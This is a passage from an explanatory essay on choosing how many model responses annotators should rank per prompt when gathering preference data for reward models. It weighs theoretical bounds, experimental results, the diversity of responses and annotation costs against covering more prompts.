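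Lee and colleagues proved the first guarantee of this kind that improves with K. Their algorithm, M-AUPO, builds each set by starting with the pair about which the current scores are most uncertain, then adding responses one at a time, up to K, as long as the average uncertainty of the set doesn't fall. After T rankings, the reward lost by trusting the learned scores to pick the best response is at most about

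$$\frac{d}{T}\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{1}{|S_t|}},$$

where $d$ is the number of features that describe a response and $|S_t|$ is the number of responses in the $t$-th set. The formula leaves out constants, logarithms and a further term that shrinks faster as T grows. If every set contains K responses, it becomes $d/\sqrt{KT}$. Ranking eight responses instead of two would halve the limit.

But T is the number of rankings, which doesn't measure the annotator's time. An annotator who produces T rankings of K responses reads KT responses, and the limit depends only on that product. Reading 900 responses gives the same guarantee whether the annotator judges 450 pairs or ranks 100 sets of nine. On this reading of the theorem, a larger K saves only the time spent on prompts, and sorting takes longer.

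Lee and colleagues also prove that no method can lose less than about $d/(K\sqrt{T})$. For a fixed number of responses read, this lower limit does shrink as K grows, in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$, so the theory does not rule out a further gain. The paper states in one place that its upper and lower limits match and in another that they match up to a factor of K, but the formulas give a gap of $\sqrt{K}$.

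The upper limit is probably the correct one. A ranking consists of K−1 successive choices, and each choice gives a bounded amount of information about the reward model's weights, however many options it offers. The information from a ranking should therefore grow no faster than K. The same bound explains why choosing the best of K responses always gives less information than two comparisons.

This is compatible with the speed-ups in the cost model, because the formulas describe only how errors shrink and ignore constant factors. When responses are equally good, a ranking is worth 0.5 comparisons per response read for K = 2, 0.9 for K = 4 and 1.2 for K = 9, and this approaches 1.5 as K grows. A gain of nearly threefold over K = 2 is valuable to someone paying annotators.

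In the simulations by Lee and colleagues, the lost reward fell as the maximum K rose from 2 to 3, 5, 7 and 10, with either loss function. On two datasets of real questions and answers, TREC-DL and Nectar, it fell as K rose from 2 to 7. The graphs plot lost reward against the number of rankings, so an annotator with K = 10 could have read five times as many responses as one with K = 2. They don't show whether K = 10 still lowers the lost reward when annotators read the same number of responses.

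Limited evidence comes from Lee and colleagues, who compared M-AUPO with two simpler methods using K = 3 and 20,000 rankings. One method showed three random responses, and the other showed the current favourite and one random response. The table gives the lost reward, which they rescaled so that the two datasets could share a graph.

| Method | Responses per question | TREC-DL | Nectar |
|---|---|---|---|
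| Favourite and a random response | 2 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Three random responses | 3 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| M-AUPO | up to 3 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

On Nectar, choosing the responses well made more difference than adding one. A third random response meant 50% more reading but gave no improvement over a sensibly chosen pair.

### Choosing which responses to show

A short ranking can also replace a choice from a longer list. In the driving and Lunar Lander tests in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, the algorithm learned no more when users chose the best of five options than when they ranked three. In the cost model, ranking three takes 176 seconds and choosing the best of five takes about 250, so ranking would take about 30% less time. However, the users in those tests were simulated and did not tire or lose track of the options.

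Choosing informative questions takes time. When the same researchers had 15 people train a real robot arm, their algorithm took about 45 seconds to choose each question, and several participants complained about the wait. A developer who samples text responses in advance can avoid this delay by choosing the questions before the annotators start work.

Mukherjee and colleagues choose which prompts to ask about when each comes with a fixed list of K responses. Like Zhu and colleagues, they assume that a response's score is a weighted sum of its features. Their method spreads the questions over the prompts so as to maximise

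$$\log\det\sum_i \pi_i A_iA_i^\top,$$

where $\pi_i$ is the share of questions that go to prompt $i$, and each column of $A_i$ is the difference between two of its responses. Prompts score highly if their responses differ in ways that the other prompts don't cover. The formula doesn't involve the annotators' answers, so a developer can solve it before collecting any.

In a version of their example, there are 1,000 prompts with two responses each, and only one prompt has a response with a certain feature, such as refusing the request. Choosing prompts at random puts about one question in 1,000 on that prompt, so the reward model learns almost nothing about the feature. The optimal plan uses half of all the questions on that prompt.

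Thekumparampil and colleagues extend the method to choosing K responses from a larger pool for the same prompt. With 100 answers and K = 10 there are about 17 trillion possible sets, so their algorithm, DopeWolfe, searches a random sample of sets at each step. In their simulations with 100 to 1,000 questions, it put fewer pairs in the wrong order than random selection did, and the errors fell as K rose from 2 to 3. On Nectar they report needing about a tenth as many questions for some results. Larger sets also did better when they tried K up to 10 or more with rankings taken from the datasets.

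Those rankings contained no random errors, so the test favoured long lists. Thekumparampil and colleagues assume a small K because people cannot judge many options well. DopeWolfe also did poorly when Lee and colleagues tested it on many different prompts. On TREC-DL it lost 0.58 in reward, twice as much as showing three random responses. Lee and colleagues explain that it treats each prompt as a separate problem, so what it learns from one does not help with the next. A reward model has to generalise to prompts that nobody has ranked, so this weakness is more serious than the original simulations suggest.

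All these methods choose from responses that already exist. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) examined whether those responses are varied enough. In a YouGov survey, 15,000 people in five countries chose between four responses to everyday prompts, three of which expressed deliberately different values. People's choices varied a great deal within every country, but nearly all of the 21 language models that answered the same prompts in English leaned towards secular values and self-expression.

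The researchers then sampled four responses at a time from one model and used GPT-4o to judge whether any of them expressed a given value. On average across the models, only 15% of these sets included a traditional response. When the researchers instead asked the model to write four responses at once that represented diverse values, 60% of sets did. Increasing K helps less than asking for variety. If every independent sample had the same chance of being traditional, nine samples would include a traditional response only 31% of the time, and reaching 60% would take 23 samples.

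This matters for the cost model, which counts every additional response as equally useful. A fifth response that nearly copies an earlier one takes as long to read as one that tries a new approach, but the reward model learns much less from it. Sun and colleagues similarly found that their reward models learned little from pairs of similar responses. Zhang and colleagues used their method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons. When a developer asks for diverse values, though, the responses may differ in values and not in the ordinary qualities, such as accuracy, that most reward models need to learn. The developer would have to ask for the kind of variety that the reward model is meant to judge.

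### More responses or more prompts

Ranking more responses per prompt leaves annotators less time for other prompts. *Llama 2* (2023), which describes a chatbot whose weights Meta released, says the main reason for collecting comparisons of two responses is that this "enables us to maximize the diversity of collected prompts". Meta collected more than a million such comparisons, in weekly batches.

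The cost model supports the reasoning. The table gives the output of one hour of work.

| K | Prompts | Responses read | Extracted pairs | Separate comparisons' worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28 | 55 | 28 | 28 |
| 4 | 16 | 64 | 96 | 57 |
| 9 | 7 | 63 | 252 | 76 |

In an hour, an annotator who compares pairs covers four times as many prompts as one who ranks nine responses per prompt, and reads nearly as many responses. The annotator who ranks nine produces 2.7 times as much evidence about how responses compare, but from only seven prompts.

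How much this matters depends on how far people's preferences change from one prompt to the next. Suppose a developer wants to learn how much people value short responses. People may value them highly in a question about opening hours and much less in a request to explain a contract. What one prompt reveals about people's general taste is then off for two reasons. The annotator's judgement contains random errors, which a longer ranking reduces, and the prompt has peculiarities, which only other prompts can average out. With $n$ prompts, the variance of the estimate is

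$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\tau^2 + \frac{1}{m}\right).$$

Here $m$ is the number of separate comparisons that each ranking is worth, and $\tau^2$ is the variance between prompts, in units of the random error in a single comparison. Survey statisticians face the same choice when they decide whether to interview several people in one household or one person in each of several households.

The next table uses the first set of invented times to compare how precise the estimate is after the same amount of work. Comparing two responses is set at 100 in each row, and higher numbers mean a more precise estimate.

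| Variance between prompts ($\tau^2$) | K = 2 | K = 3 | K = 4 | K = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 166 | 207 | 273 |
| 0.25 | 100 | 133 | 136 | 92 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 117 | 111 | 64 |
| 1 | 100 | 102 | 90 | 46 |

Ranking nine responses per prompt is best only if preferences hardly vary between prompts. Four is better than nine once $\tau^2$ exceeds about 0.05, and two is better than four above about 0.7. The table is a simplification, because a reward model takes the prompt as input and can learn that brevity matters more for some questions than others. If anything, this makes varied prompts more valuable, since the model needs training examples of both kinds of question to learn the difference. A developer could estimate $\tau^2$ in a pilot by having several people rank the same responses to a few dozen prompts, then checking how much more preferences differ between prompts than between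 people on the same prompt.

Mukherjee and colleagues prove that an optimal plan for collecting rankings needs at most $d(d+1)/2$ different prompts for $d$ features, or 5,050 for 100 features, and can reuse them. The proof assumes a linear reward model whose fixed features already capture everything relevant. A language model's features change during training, and it can memorise texts, as happened with InstructGPT's shuffled pairs, so relying on a small set of prompts is riskier for a real reward model.

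Developers can also spread the effort of understanding a prompt over several comparisons by collecting them within one conversation. Lambert's *Preference Data* describes annotators judging two responses at every turn and continuing with the preferred one. By the second turn the annotator already knows what the conversation is about, and every turn is also a new prompt. However, the model has to answer while the annotator waits, and the annotator who writes the next message also judges the replies to it. Lambert raises the worry that such annotators may reward flattery, and notes that this remains an open question.

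### What developers do in 2025 and 2026

Recent practice mostly uses small sets of responses. Zhang and colleagues describe four responses as the most that annotators usually see, and Mukherjee and colleagues call two "arguably the most common case". Lambert says the most common format is a scale that compares two responses, sometimes with eight steps, and that developers usually reduce the answers to a simple preference before training. InstructGPT's sets of up to nine are therefore unusual. Few commercial developers describe how they collect human data, so the evidence about them is limited. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with both its complete human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

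His account of how companies buy the data suggests another reason for keeping to pairs. A small contract costs about $500,000 and delivers data in weekly batches over about six weeks. The buyer spends the first weeks working out instructions with the supplier and often discards much of the early data. Data that doesn't fit the buyer's training software quickly goes out of date, since the model that wrote the responses keeps changing. A team whose software and instructions assume two responses has good reason not to change the format mid-contract, even if rankings would produce more evidence per hour.

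Saving reading time is a weaker reason to rank responses when language models do the judging, because they read quickly and boredom isn't a concern. *TaP* (2025), which describes a way to generate preference data automatically, has several language models judge every pair of selected responses to a prompt. Each model judges every pair twice, once in each order, because these models tend to favour a particular position. Four responses therefore take 12 judgements from each model. *TaP* uses this method despite the extra judgements because comparisons are expected to be more precise than separate scores.

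*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) takes the opposite approach, using an algorithm to choose one pair of responses for each prompt. A language model scores each response in the pair from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and how well it follows instructions. The researchers chose a language model over human annotators to make large comparisons affordable, and say they do not mean to replace human judgements entirely. Both projects use extra computation in place of human time, which would otherwise be the main expense, so neither shows how many responses a person should rank.

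### When to show more responses, and when fewer

The cost model and the variance between prompts determine the best K for each kind of task. The table shows the best K between 2 and 9 for each of the three sets of invented times.

| Task | $\tau^2$ = 0 | $\tau^2$ = 0.25 | $\tau^2$ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium prompt, short responses | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| Short prompt, long responses | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| Long document, short summaries | 9 | 6 | 4 |

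All these values would be lower if annotators got careless in long lists or if the responses resembled each other. Precision also changes little near the optimum. For the first task with $\tau^2$ at 0.25, ranking three responses instead of four lowers precision by only 2%. A developer who is unsure can safely start with three or four.

Ranking many responses per prompt (a large K) makes most sense when the annotator has to do a lot of work before judging any of them, such as reading a long document or solving the problem in the prompt. A mathematician who spends ten minutes working out the right answer can then check six attempts quickly, and comparing only two would waste most of that preparation. The same applies when prompts are scarce, for instance because they come from a few real customers or need an expert to write them. Ranking more responses to the same prompts may then be the only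 way to collect more comparisons.

Comparing two responses is better when prompts are plentiful and varied, the responses are long, and the annotator can understand each prompt quickly. It also suits a developer who has only one model to sample from and no way to make its responses differ, since a third or fourth response would add little.

K doesn't have to be the same for every prompt. It varied for InstructGPT, and a developer could set it according to the length of the prompt and the responses, for example by having annotators rank six summaries of a report but two drafts of an essay. Annotators would need instructions that work for rankings of different sizes, and the developer would have to decide how much weight each ranking gets in the training loss.
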